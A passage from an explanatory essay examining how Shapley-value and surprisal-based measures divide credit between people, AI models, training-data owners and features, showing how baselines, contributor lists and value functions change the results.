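Moving the baseline from zero to chance lowers the human share with GPT-4o and raises it with Llama, although the answers are the same. In both cases, the change subtracts 12.5 points of credit from the person and 12.5 from the model. With GPT-4o, the person's credit falls from 32 of 79.5 points (40%) to 19.5 of 54.5 (36%), while the model stays 15.5 points ahead.

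With Llama, the choice of baseline changes even the sign of the interaction. The pair achieves less than the sum of what each achieves alone when accuracy is measured from zero, but slightly more when it is measured from chance. The +2 is uncertain, because Chang and colleagues' figures for people who went straight to the chatbot imply a joint accuracy of about 69%, which would reduce it to roughly zero.

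The baseline could also be something other than zero or chance. A student who could neither use GPT-4o nor answer in person might have asked a friend, and the friend's score would then be the baseline. With the same formula and the same experiment, the student's share of the joint result with GPT-4o is 0% if the friend gets 64% right and −32% if the friend gets 70% right.

$v(H)$ and $v(M)$ also contain less visible baselines. Even when the person is treated as absent, somebody has to put the question to the model, and the result depends on how they do it. The 71% and 39% come from a standard test format in which the model sees a few worked examples and must reply with a single letter. Chang and colleagues also tried pasting in the question and letting the model answer freely, as it would for an ordinary user. This way, GPT-4o gets about 87% right and Llama about 64%, averaged over the questions.

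These figures change the human share much more than the choice between a baseline of zero and one of chance. Llama alone now does better than people alone, so the human share falls from 62% to 44% with a baseline of zero, and from 68% to 41% with a baseline of chance. With GPT-4o, it falls from 40% to 30% with a baseline of zero, and from 36% to 21% with a baseline of chance. GPT-4o alone, at 87%, also does better than people working with GPT-4o, so adding a person to the model makes the result worse on average. The person still gets 30% with a baseline of zero because the rule also counts the order in which the person comes first and raises the score from zero to 55.5%.

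To find out how people lowered the score, Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of them. Often the person had asked a related but different question, or had left out a crucial detail.

The 55.5% for people alone involves a similar choice. Participants had to promise not to use other tools, so "without the model" also means without a search engine. People would probably have scored higher with a search engine, which would have raised their share.

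### Synergy and interaction

Riedl and Weidmann report "substantial synergy" with both models, which is consistent with an interaction of −47 points because they measure something different. They define synergy as the improvement due to the joint process, "not reducible to either the human's or the AI's contribution alone". Their main measure of it, which gives the 24 and 16 points, is the *boost*, the difference between how well people do with the AI and how well they do alone.

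The boost does not subtract what the model can do alone. If people copied every answer from a perfect answer key, their accuracy would rise from 55.5% to 100%, a boost of 44.5 points. With a baseline of zero, the interaction would be −55.5 points, because the key alone is already 100% accurate and the people add nothing to it.

Much of the negative interaction reflects questions that people and GPT-4o could both answer alone, so it doesn't show that people worked badly with the model, either. Their solo scores add up to 126.5%, and no pair can score more than 100%. Even a perfect joint score would therefore give an interaction of −26.5 points with a baseline of zero, or −1.5 points with a baseline of chance.

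Riedl and Weidmann know that some of the boost comes from copying, and they test whether all of it does. People improved even on questions that the model usually got wrong alone, which would be surprising if they were only copying its answers. This test is weaker than it looks, because they classify questions by how the model did in the standard test format with worked examples. Llama's accuracy on elementary mathematics was 43% when it had to reply with a letter and 88% when it could write freely. In an ordinary chat, it would therefore correctly answer some of the questions that it supposedly couldn't.

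A later part of their analysis avoids this problem by using the free-text results for questions that both the person and the model would probably get wrong alone. On these, the pairs did 4.6 points better than they would have by always choosing the answer of whichever was more accurate on that question. I find this the most convincing evidence of synergy in the paper, though the gain is much smaller than 24 points.

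Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older experiment, which shows how much an average share can leave out. People answered 20 questions from the law school admission test, either alone or with fixed advice from an AI that they couldn't talk to. People alone got 58.2% right, the AI alone got 65%, and people with the AI's advice got 69.3%. With a baseline of zero, the AI's Shapley value is about 38 points, or 55% of the total.

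On the 13 questions that the AI got right, its average Shapley value is about 62 points. On the other seven it is −7, because people who saw the wrong advice did 14 points worse than people who saw none. By additivity, these figures average to the overall 38 over all 20 questions. But someone told only that the AI deserves 55% of the credit would be unlikely to guess that it did harm on a third of the questions.

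### Features that a model does not use

Most of the research on baselines comes from a different use of the Shapley value, explaining a model's predictions. For example, a bank's model might take an applicant's age, income and debts and produce a risk score. *Feature attribution* divides the score among these inputs, called *features*, which are now the players. Chen and colleagues point out that a machine-learning model doesn't come with the kind of value function Shapley's rule needs. The bank's model can't run without a value for income, so someone has to decide what to enter when income counts as absent. There are three common choices.

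The simplest option is a *fixed baseline*, which replaces every absent feature with a set value such as zero or the average. Zero can be a bad choice because its meaning is often arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give an example of a model that uses height, weight and gender to make a prediction about a man. His gender gets a credit of 0 if the data record men as 0 and women as 1, but −10 if the codes are swapped, even though the man and the prediction are the same. Using the average as the baseline solves the problem in this example, but it compares the man with someone who is half male and half female.

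The *marginal* approach fills in the absent features with values from people picked at random from the data, and averages the predictions. Herren and colleagues show that the resulting Shapley values are the average of those calculated for each baseline separately. This makes the result less dependent on any one baseline, although someone still has to choose the group to draw from. The method also produces combinations of features that no real person could have, such as being 19 years old with 30 years of work experience, and the model's predictions for these may not mean much.

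The *conditional* approach avoids impossible people by drawing the absent values only from cases that match the features already known. If the applicant is 19, it fills in the work history of another 19-year-old. However, Sundararajan and Najmi found that this approach can credit a feature the model never uses.

In their example, a model takes two features, x and y, but does not use x and outputs the square of y. In nearly all of the data, x is 1 and y is either 1 or 2, so the average prediction is about 2.5. In one rare case, x and y are both 5 and the prediction is 25. If x is 5, y must be 5 as well, so knowing x alone raises the expected prediction to 25. Knowing y alone does the same. Because the two features have the same effect alone, the two-player formula gives each half of the 22.5 points above average.

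This doesn't contradict the theorem. The dummy axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to $v$, but under the conditional approach x adds a great deal to $v$, even though it adds nothing to the model's own calculation. People usually want to know about that calculation.

The problem also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a simple model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features for each of 442 patients. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional approach gave credit to the other seven features too, while a fixed baseline gave them none. They also note that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data would give all ten features equal credit. Each value would then be unique to one patient, so any one feature would identify the patient and therefore the prediction. Whichever feature came first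 would get all the credit, and averaging over the orders would give each feature a tenth.

This can affect the conclusion of an audit. Suppose a lender has promised not to use applicants' sex and has kept the promise. The conditional approach may still give sex a substantial share of the credit for a refusal, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the lender had lied. But the lender may use another feature that closely tracks sex. The conditional approach could help an auditor who is worried about that, while a fixed baseline would give sex no credit and could falsely reassure the auditor.

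### Is it enough to state the baseline?

Defenders of the Shapley value have a good reply to much of this, which is that people use different baselines to answer different questions. Herren and colleagues summarise one version, in which the general method is sound and users have to work out which variety suits their problem.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the point with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If the baseline is 0 for both features, each gets half the credit. If the baseline is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the second gets all the credit. Both divisions are valid for their baselines. Riedl and Weidmann's boost also depends on a baseline, since it measures the change from a person working alone to that person working with the model. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to state such choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist for doing so.

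I think this reply succeeds when the purpose of the question determines the baseline. Chang and colleagues paid participants ten cents for each correct answer. For dividing that money between a participant and the chatbot's owner, zero would be the natural baseline, because if neither had taken part there would have been no bonus. For comparing how much the two knew, chance is more natural, since someone who knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right by guessing.

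Sometimes different people have good reasons to want different baselines. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that when a bank explains a refusal, it could use a baseline with the same age as the applicant. Age would then get no credit, and the explanation would cover only things that the applicant can change. This helps an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next year, but it is useless to one who suspects the bank of age discrimination, because age would get zero credit however the model used it.

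Stating the baseline helps only if readers take it into account. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they represent absent features. They showed the explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate. Three versions, including the conditional one and the one with a fixed baseline at the average, raised by about half the odds that reviewers reported higher confidence. The version with a baseline of zero did best on a common automated test of explanations, but reviewers rated it the least clear.

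The experiment didn't test whether a note about the baseline would have helped. But if fraud analysts become more confident without becoming more accurate, I wouldn't expect most readers of "40% human" to ask what baseline the 40% is relative to.

With only two contributors, a simple alternative is to publish the values themselves, which nobody can recover from a share such as "40% human". In this case, people alone scored 55.5%, GPT-4o alone scored 71% under the standard test format, and the two together scored 79.5%. Readers can then choose a baseline and work out the share, or notice that the model would have scored 87% if someone had just pasted in the question.

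## Who counts as a contributor and what counts as value

If an essay needs both a person and a language model, the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. But someone could equally well list the model as two contributors, its training data and its training method. The essay needs both of those too, so the person's share falls to 1/3, even though the essay and how it was made haven't changed.

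The person can do the same. Listing the person's idea and editing separately makes four indispensable contributors and brings the person's share back to 1/2. Adding enough entries for either side can bring its share as close to 100% as desired.

Shapley's axioms don't prevent this, because they apply only after somebody has drawn up the list of contributors and chosen a value function.

### Splitting and copying

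The list of contributors also matters when nobody is indispensable. Suppose Holmes puts 2 grams of poison in Moriarty's tea, Watson puts in 1, and 1 gram is lethal. Holmes and Watson each get half the credit. If we list Holmes's 2 grams as separate contributors, there are three lethal doses. Each dose comes first in a third of the possible orders, so Holmes gets 2/3 of the credit.

Splitting can also lower a share. Suppose Holmes has only 1 gram and adds it as two half-gram doses, while Watson again adds 1 gram. Watson's dose is the fatal one unless both of Holmes's are already in the tea, which happens in a third of the orders. Watson gets 2/3 and Holmes 1/3, although they used the same amount.

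Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that listing a copy of your contribution as an extra contributor never lowers your total Shapley value and can raise it. This holds when contributors add less to larger groups and a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original.

In their example, one of three contributors adds 3 when joining first, 2 on average when joining second, and 1 when joining third. Each position is equally likely, so the contributor's Shapley value is the average, 2. If the contributor is copied, only the version that joins first adds anything. That version tends to join earlier than a single contributor would, when there is more to add, so the two versions' combined Shapley value rises to 7/3.

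### The false-name theorem

These effects matter most when money depends on the shares. Suppose a company pays the owners of its training data by Shapley value, and an owner can register under several names. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, proved that no payment rule can meet both of these requirements in every case:

- Every registered name receives exactly its Shapley value.
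- No owner can increase their total payment by registering under more names.

One example is enough for the proof. The data of owners A and B are worthless separately and worth 1 together, so each owner receives 1/2. A then registers as A1 and A2 and splits the data between them so that the data are worth 1 only if A1, A2 and B all take part. Each name now has a Shapley value of 1/3, so A receives 2/3. A therefore gains from the false name under any rule that assigns Shapley values. If A splits the data among $k$ names in the same way, A receives $k/(k+1)$.

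The theorem doesn't imply that splitting always increases a contributor's total share, as Holmes's half-gram doses show. The theorem's example uses only two of the Shapley value's four axioms. Symmetry requires equal shares for the indispensable names, and efficiency requires the shares to add up to 1. Any other rule that satisfies both has the same problem.

One way to remove the gain from splitting is to give up efficiency. The *Banzhaf value* averages marginal contributions, giving every possible group the same weight. In the example, A1, A2 and B each get 1/4, so A still gets 1/2 in total and gains nothing by splitting. However, the three shares add up to only 3/4. Scaling them to add up to 1 gives each name 1/3 again, so A once more gains by splitting.

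Burnat and Davidson also simulated a market in which eight owners each supplied 60 examples to train a simple classifier. An owner who split their data among three names increased their total Shapley payment by 60%. Copying examples across two names increased it by 74%. Paying a fixed amount per example removed the gain from splitting, but copying then raised the payment by 77%.

### Grouping names by owner

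Burnat and Davidson fix this by grouping the names that belong to the same owner and calculating the Shapley value for groups instead of names. Copies within a group count only once, and the rule for dividing a group's payment must not give an owner more for having more names. If the groups are right, an owner gains nothing by using false names. In the simulation, the 60% gain from splitting disappeared.

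This only works if someone knows who the owners are. When software grouped examples by similarity instead, it eliminated the gain from copying but not the gain from splitting, because two halves of a dataset may not resemble each other. A looser standard of similarity made the problem worse, as the software then grouped data from unrelated owners and splitting raised the payment by 84%. Stopping a clean split takes outside evidence, such as identity checks or links between accounts.

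Identity checks can settle who should receive a payment, but they don't help much with the essay, because nobody used a false name. The contributors can be accurately described as "a person and a model" or as "a person, training data and a training method". Grouping them by legal owner might even split the model, since the company may own the training method but not all of the training texts.

### The Owen value

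The mathematician Guillermo Owen published an older fix in 1977. It also groups contributors, into what he called *unions*, but still counts each member as a separate contributor. As Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) describe it, the method first divides the total among the unions, then divides each union's share among its members, using the Shapley value both times.

He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give the formula for contributor $i$:

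$$\text{Ow}_i=\sum_{R}\sum_{S}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(b-|S|-1)!}{b!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup S)\bigr]$$

There are $m$ unions, and $i$'s own union has $b$ members. $R$ runs over every set of other unions, $Q_R$ is the set of everyone in those unions, and $S$ runs over every set of the other members of $i$'s union. The result is $i$'s average marginal contribution over only those orders in which each union's members arrive consecutively.

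A union's members together receive the Shapley value the union would have if the unions were the only contributors. *Necessary players and values* (2024) points out that the equivalent two-level version of the Banzhaf value lacks this property. If the training data and the training method form a union, they get 1/4 each and the person keeps 1/2. Listing the model as a hundred pieces wouldn't change the person's share, as long as all the pieces stay in the union.

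But someone still has to choose the unions. In the simplified version of the 3SUM proof, Claude, the early-1980s mathematics and the Anthropic employee were all indispensable, and one can argue for each of the groupings below.

| Union | Claude | Mathematics | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Claude and employee (both at Anthropic)** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Claude and mathematics (the model very likely learned it)** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
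| **Mathematics and employee (the human side)** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The Owen value also gives indispensable unions equal credit regardless of their size, so one person would get as much as a union of a million authors. We could weight each union by its number of members, but then the union of training data and training method would get 2/3 of the credit for the essay, and listing more members would again increase a union's share.

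In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) show that splitting data among several names, which they call a *shell company attack*, raises the expected payment when the benefit of extra data levels off in a certain way. They propose a different solution, which is to calculate a Shapley value for each data point and pay each owner the sum for their points. The total then doesn't depend on how anyone groups the points.

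If the person, the data and the method are the smallest units, this approach gives the person 1/3 of the credit for the essay, whereas the Owen value gives 1/2. Both approaches prevent the manipulation they were designed to prevent, but they disagree even in one of the simplest possible cases.

Lee and colleagues' method also assumes that the data points are fixed, but Burnat and Davidson note that owners can copy or paraphrase their points. Even honest owners have to decide whether to count a book as one data point or each page as one, and there is no obvious way to divide a person into points.

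An owner's value also depends on how many other owners there are. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) calculated that the value of one unchanged dataset typically shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$ as the number of owners, $n$, grows. Going from 1,000 owners to 2,000 therefore cuts it by about 45%. The result assumes that the new owners are drawn at random from one population. They had to choose some such assumption because there is no standard way to add contributors to a game.

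### Three ways to measure the same model

Even if everyone agrees on the contributors, they still need a value function. For training data, this usually measures how well a model performs after training on a given set of examples. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) examined three choices that go into this function, none of which changes the final model. Semivalues are the family of weighted averages of marginal contributions that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

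An analyst must choose how to score very small groups. The Shapley value requires a score for a model trained on, say, three examples, although nobody would use such a model. The analyst can train it anyway, or treat any group below some size as no better than an untrained model. Diehl and Wilson considered cut-offs of up to 10% of the data.

They also compared two measures of error for models that predict a number, the average squared error and its square root. Both measures rank models in the same order, but they can divide credit differently. Suppose two datasets help to predict house prices. The typical error (the square root) is 10,000 dollars with neither dataset or with only the first, 2,000 dollars with only the second, and zero with both. The first dataset gets 10% of the credit for reducing the typical error, but only 2% for reducing the squared error.

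For models that sort cases into two classes, they varied the penalty for a false alarm from one to one and a half times the benefit of a correct detection.

They tried these choices on five datasets and recorded each data point's best and worst result. On a credit dataset, the choice of cut-off could change the median point's payout by about five times the average payout, and some points' payouts by up to fifteen times the average.

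The ranking of the points also changed. In every dataset, some points hardly moved, but the median point could move substantially. The cut-off for small groups affected the Shapley value especially strongly. The Banzhaf value was far more stable in that test because it gives small groups little weight, but it did no better than the Shapley value on the other two choices.

Engineers sometimes use such rankings to clean a dataset by dropping the bottom 10% of points. Diehl and Wilson found that between 2% and 5% of all points would be dropped under one version of the value function and kept under another. That is a substantial difference for a rule that drops only 10% of the points.

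A dishonest analyst could try several defensible value functions and publish the one that most favours a friend. To test different cut-offs, the analyst can reuse the same trained models, so trying every option takes little more computation than trying one. This would be hard to detect because the published figures would still be Shapley values.

### Testing whether the measure matters

An analyst can at least check how much the result depends on the choice of measure. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) ranked data points by their contribution to each of two common measures of a classifier's performance. *Accuracy* is the fraction of cases that the classifier gets right. The *F1 score* combines the fraction of flagged cases that are real with the fraction of real cases that the classifier flags.

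The correlation between two rankings is 1 when their orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Across eight datasets, the correlation for the Shapley value ranged from 0.95 on breast cancer data to −0.47 on credit data, where points that ranked high for accuracy tended to rank low for F1. The Banzhaf value gave a correlation of 0.87 on the credit data and was more stable than the Shapley value on most of the datasets.

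Their test for this problem relies on additivity. If an analyst scores a model by a weighted mixture of two measures, each data point's value is the same mixture of its values under the two measures. So we can plot every data point on a plane, with its value under one measure on the horizontal axis and its value under the other on the vertical. Each mixture corresponds to a direction on this plane and ranks the data points by how far they lie along it.

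The test rotates the direction and records how far it has to turn before a chosen number of pairs swap places. Averaging this angle over all starting directions and dividing by the largest possible average gives a robustness score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if all the points lie on one line through the origin. Once the values under both measures are available, the score takes very little extra computation.

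The score covers only mixtures of the measures the analyst puts in. Accuracy and F1 fit this framework only approximately, and some other common measures don't fit it at all. A low score is a good reason not to trust the ranking, but it doesn't help the analyst decide which measure to use.

### The Shapley Royalty Share

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, apply the Shapley value to a practical question. When a customer pays for a picture or a text from an AI model, how much should each copyright owner in the training data receive? Accuracy makes little sense as a measure here, because a poem has no correct answer. They use the probability that a model would produce the same output:

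$$v(S)=\log\frac{p_S(x)}{p_\varnothing(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the output, $p_S(x)$ is its probability under a model trained on the works of the owners in $S$, and $p_\varnothing(x)$ is its probability under a baseline model, such as one trained only on public-domain works. The scheme calculates each owner's Shapley value, replaces negative values with zero, and divides each value by the total to get the owner's *Shapley Royalty Share*.

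Suppose two writers, Clara and Omar, own the copyrighted works and the model produces a short poem. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithm is to base 2, so the values are in bits.

| Copyrighted training data | Probability of the poem | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | $2^{-40}$ | 0 |
| **Clara's works** | $2^{-30}$ | 10 |
| **Omar's works** | $2^{-36}$ | 4 |
| **Both** | $2^{-28}$ | 12 |

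Clara adds 10 bits if she comes first and 8 if she comes second, so her Shapley value is 9 and her share is 75%. Omar's share is 25%.

Wang and colleagues tested the scheme by adding different combinations of paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt to an image model's training data. The painter whose style a picture most resembled got the largest share. In a test with photographs of aquarium fish, the training photographs ranked as expected, with aquarium fish first, followed by other fish, aquatic mammals and furniture.

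The scheme has both of the problems described above. If Clara registers a second copy of her works under another name, and the copy has no effect on the model, her share rises from 75% to 78%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that owners could manipulate the shares by splitting, merging or copying their data, and leave a defence to future work. Lee and colleagues list the scheme among those vulnerable to shell companies.

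The list matters even more when it includes the company that trains the model. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the company as an indispensable contributor, so that a group without it has a value of zero. In the poem example, this gives the company 53% of the revenue. If we instead list the company's programmers and its data centre as two indispensable contributors, they get 69% between them.

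The value function is also a choice. Using the probability itself instead of its logarithm would rank any two models in the same order, but it would reduce Clara's share of the writers' money from 75% to 62%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithm is a proxy for the revenue each combination of works would have earned, which nobody knows. They add that the efficiency axiom loses its meaning once the scheme keeps only the ratios between the owners' credits.

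In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on logos from Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, then asked it for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL. The four brands got nearly equal shares. The researchers welcome this because it avoids favouring any of the four. But each brand would then collect about a quarter of the royalties for a DHL logo, which has nothing to do with any of them. Because the shares are ratios, the scheme pays out all the money set aside for copyright owners, however little their works contributed in total.

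### Agreeing on a rule for payment

Still, a payment rule doesn't have to measure how much credit each party deserves. Business partners can agree to split their profits 60–40 without believing that one of them caused 60% of every sale. Copyright owners and an AI company could likewise adopt the Shapley Royalty Share by contract. The shares would add up to the whole payment and, unlike a flat fee per work, would generally be larger for owners whose works made the output more likely.

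The contract would have to fix everything the theory leaves open: the list of owners, the treatment of copies, the baseline model, the value function and the company's cut. The owners would need to prove their identities. The parties would be wise to choose the value function before anyone has calculated what each owner would receive under each version, because an analyst can easily pick a favourable one.

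The scheme is practical only for a few owners, because an exact calculation needs a model for every possible group of owners. Four owners require 16 models, and 20 require more than a million. Wang and colleagues expect it to work best with a handful of large owners, and they suggest calculating shares for a sample of outputs and using the average for the rest. Other methods estimate Shapley values from fewer models, but a very small owner's share would be tiny and possibly noisy.

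The scheme doesn't count the customer who wrote the prompt as a contributor. It calculates every probability with the prompt held fixed, so the customer's share is always zero, regardless of the prompt's length.

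## Measuring the human share of a text

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024; formally published in 2026) compares how probable a text is with and without the prompt, which the royalty scheme never does for the poem. The paper's score is the fraction of the text's *surprisal* that disappears when the model is given what the person typed.

The score gives almost any prompt and output a human share between 0 and 1, and the results look sensible in ordinary cases. But a person can greatly raise their share by asking the model to copy a few random codes into the text.

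### Surprisal with and without the prompt

The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, measured in *nats*. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 1/1000 has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, their surprisals add up to the surprisal of the whole text.

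If $x$ is the person's input and $y$ is the finished text, the human share is

$$\phi=\frac{I(y)-I(y\mid x)}{I(y)}=1-\frac{I(y\mid x)}{I(y)}$$

Here $I(y)$ is the surprisal of the text under a model without the person's prompt, and $I(y\mid x)$ is its surprisal under a model given that prompt. Suppose a text has a surprisal of 100 nats without the prompt and 40 with it. The prompt removes 60 of the 100 nats, so the human share is 0.6.

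The model gets the other 40 nats by default. They measure how unpredictable its choices still were given the prompt, not anything it achieved. A model picks its tokens partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. Xie and colleagues found that raising the temperature generally lowers the human share, even though the person has done nothing different. At the lowest temperature, the model always picks the most probable token, so the prompt determines the entire text. If the score used the actual probability of picking each token, "essay on the French Revolution please" would get a human share of 100% at that temperature.

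To test the score, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They had language models write new versions from decreasing amounts of human material: the full text to polish, a summary, the title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. The scores generally fell with each reduction, as they should.

Three annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of cases and picked the case in each pair with the higher human contribution. Their majority verdict agreed with the score in 95.93% of the pairs. But Xie and colleagues had included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left out the closest cases. They had also defined human contribution for the annotators as the information in the input relative to the total information in the output, so the annotators were estimating the same ratio that the software calculates. Their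 agreement doesn't show that people would call this ratio "human contribution" if nobody had told them to.

Agreement on pairs also supports only a ranking. Xie and colleagues report a human contribution of 92.86% for one real editing request to ChatGPT and 16.14% for one creative-writing request. The order is plausible, but the validation does not support the percentages.

### Eight random codes

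In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) found a simple way to raise a person's score without adding anything people care about. They asked a model to write a news article from a headline and to include a handful of random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11. These codes are almost perfectly predictable from the prompt and impossible to guess without it. The person therefore gets nearly full credit for the codes' tokens, although the codes add nothing to the news.

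The table gives average scores for articles by Llama-3.1-8B. The rows with codes cover 300 articles, and the other rows cover 30 of those articles.

| What the person supplied | Human share |
|---|---|
| **A full draft to polish** | 0.85 |
| **A headline and eight codes, with the codes on record** | 0.75 |
| **A summary** | 0.71 |
| **A headline** | 0.54 |
| **A subject** | 0.49 |
| **A headline and eight codes, with the codes hidden** | 0.23 |

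A person who supplies a headline and eight meaningless codes gets more credit than one who supplies the article's key ideas. If the software scores the same articles without the codes in the prompt, their scores are far below those of articles from someone who supplied only a subject.

Adding codes to a request could also change how the model writes the rest of the article. To rule this out, Amin and colleagues took finished articles, added a line of eight codes to the end of each, and scored each resulting text several times, changing only the prompt shown to the scoring model. With Llama, the average score was 0.17 when the prompt contained no codes, about 0.43 when it contained different codes in the same format, and 0.68 when it contained the right ones. So about half of the 0.51 rise came from showing the model the format of the codes, and the other half from showing it the exact codes.

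They repeated this with seven models on 300 news articles. Showing the right codes raised the average score by 32 to 51 points, depending on the model, and raised the score in all 2,100 cases. On 200 scientific abstracts, with three of the models, the average score rose by 43 to 47 points.

When the models had to work the codes into articles themselves, they copied 65% to 99% of the codes correctly. These articles scored 13 to 27 points higher than articles written without codes. Hiding the codes from the scoring model lowered the same articles' scores by 51 to 84 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's articles averaged a score of 85% human when the scoring model had the full prompt and 15% when it had only the visible request.

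The company that runs a chatbot may keep a record of everything the model received, including instructions and documents that other software added, while a teacher sees only what the student typed. The two could easily reach opposite conclusions about who wrote the essay, even if both calculated the score correctly and no one cheated.

Xie and colleagues had tried to distort their own score by telling the model to choose words it rarely uses, or to imitate human writing. Neither instruction changed the score much. Amin and colleagues point out that these instructions, unlike the codes, give the model no information about which particular words to expect.

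### Why the codes earn so much credit

A short calculation explains these results. Divide the text into consecutive parts, such as an article and a line of codes. Let $S_k$ be the surprisal of part $k$ without the prompt and $T_k$ its surprisal with the prompt, in each case given the parts before it. Surprisals add up, so the score for the whole text is

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_k (S_k-T_k)}{\sum_k S_k}=\sum_k \frac{S_k}{\sum_j S_j}\left(1-\frac{T_k}{S_k}\right)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k$$

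The second step multiplies and divides each term by $S_k$. The term in brackets, $\phi_k$, is the score that part $k$ would get alone, and $w_k$ is that part's fraction of the total surprisal. The human share is therefore the average of the parts' scores, weighted by each part's surprisal without the prompt.

In Amin and colleagues' example, an article has 400 nats of surprisal and a score of 0.40. Someone adds a line of codes with 100 nats and a score of 0.95. The new score is

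$$0.8\times 0.40+0.2\times 0.95=0.51$$

The codes raise the human share by 11 points because they account for a fifth of the surprisal. For Llama, the effect was large because eight codes accounted for about half of the surprisal in an article of around 200 words.

Under the formula, the score of the longer text always lies between the scores of its parts, so adding codes raises the score only if the article's own score is lower than theirs. Adding codes did not raise the score of Llama's polished drafts, which was already about 0.85. Small additions don't raise the score much. In a trial with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, requiring two rare words in the article raised it by only about 3 points, because two words account for little of the total surprisal.

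Deleting anything that looks like a code before scoring would stop this trick, but names, quotations and technical terms are also hard to guess and easy to copy. A filter that removed all of these would also remove real measurements from a scientific abstract. Someone would have to judge which details matter, and surprisal doesn't help with that.

Amin and colleagues agree that the codes are information the person supplied, and that they count by definition if "contribution" means every bit that the prompt supplies. They also note that a code can be the whole point of a laboratory protocol. For tasks such as writing a news story, however, they object that the measure changes when random codes are inserted, although it should stay the same because the codes change no event, claim or argument.

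The score measures how much a given prompt helps a given model predict a given text. Xie and colleagues themselves warn against equating this with creativity or originality. Calling it the human contribution causes difficulty because most people who ask about that are asking about something else.

The experiments cover only English news and scientific abstracts, and each model scored its own writing, which may make the score especially sensitive to exact copying. A human reader would also notice a line of codes at the end of a news story, though this matters more for catching cheats than for finding out what the score measures.

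### Comparing a person with a model working alone

In the table, a subject alone receives almost half the credit, though subjects in Xie and colleagues' news data averaged about four words. A likely reason for the high score is that the baseline model is given no instructions. Without them, it assigns a low probability to a news article, let alone one about a particular subject, so even the shortest request greatly reduces surprisal.

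Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, object to this baseline because nobody can ask for a document without describing the task. Suppose the text in the first example has a surprisal of 60 nats given only a description of the task, and 40 nats given the person's full prompt. Measured from the task description, the prompt removes 20 of the 60 nats, so the human share falls from 60% to 33%.

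Their own method goes further than changing the baseline in the formula. They took the name from a baseball statistic that compares a player with a replacement any team could hire cheaply. In their method, the replacement is a document that a language model writes from the task description alone. For a news article, the task description is the headline, and the procedure works like this:

1. The model writes its own article from the headline, at about the same length as the person's article.
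2. The model extracts a list of facts from each article. Each fact has a subject, a verb and an object, plus any number, date or quotation.
3. The model writes a new article from the headline and the person's facts, and another from the headline and the facts in its own article. The software measures how surprising each of these would be to a model that had seen only the headline.
4. If the article based on the person's facts is significantly more surprising, the software deletes about a tenth of the facts from both lists and repeats the comparison.
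5. The procedure stops when a statistical test no longer finds a difference. The score is the fraction of the facts deleted by then.

The software repeats the extraction and rewriting several times to average out chance variation. It scores only the model's rewritten versions of the person's sentences, so most differences in style should disappear.

Sharma and colleagues wanted a method that would be fair to someone like a peer reviewer who finds four specific flaws in a paper and asks a chatbot to write them up. The chatbot produces nearly all the words, but the flaws are what the journal needs. The method should credit the reviewer for any flaws that a model wouldn't have found given only the paper and the reviewing instructions.

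With Llama-3.1-8B as the comparison model, 100 human-written news articles had a median score of 0.7. Articles that Llama wrote from the same headlines had a median of 0. Using Llama to translate the human-written articles into German or Korean and back changed the wording considerably but made little difference to the results for the whole collection.

One of the articles was about arrests in Venezuela. In one run, the software deleted seven of the ten facts before the difference disappeared, for a score of 0.7. The deleted facts included the names of people arrested and the places where they were arrested. The three remaining facts included the arrest of six members of the military and police, which is the main news but was already in the headline.

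The score also depends on the order of deletion. In that run, the software first deleted whichever fact made the article most surprising. The same article scored 1.0 with a simpler version that always deletes the last fact on the list. For example, an article might have ten facts, only the first of which would surprise the model. Deleting the most surprising fact first gives a score of 0.1, while deleting from the end gives 1.0 because the surprising fact is deleted last. Across the human articles, the two versions' rankings were only weakly correlated.

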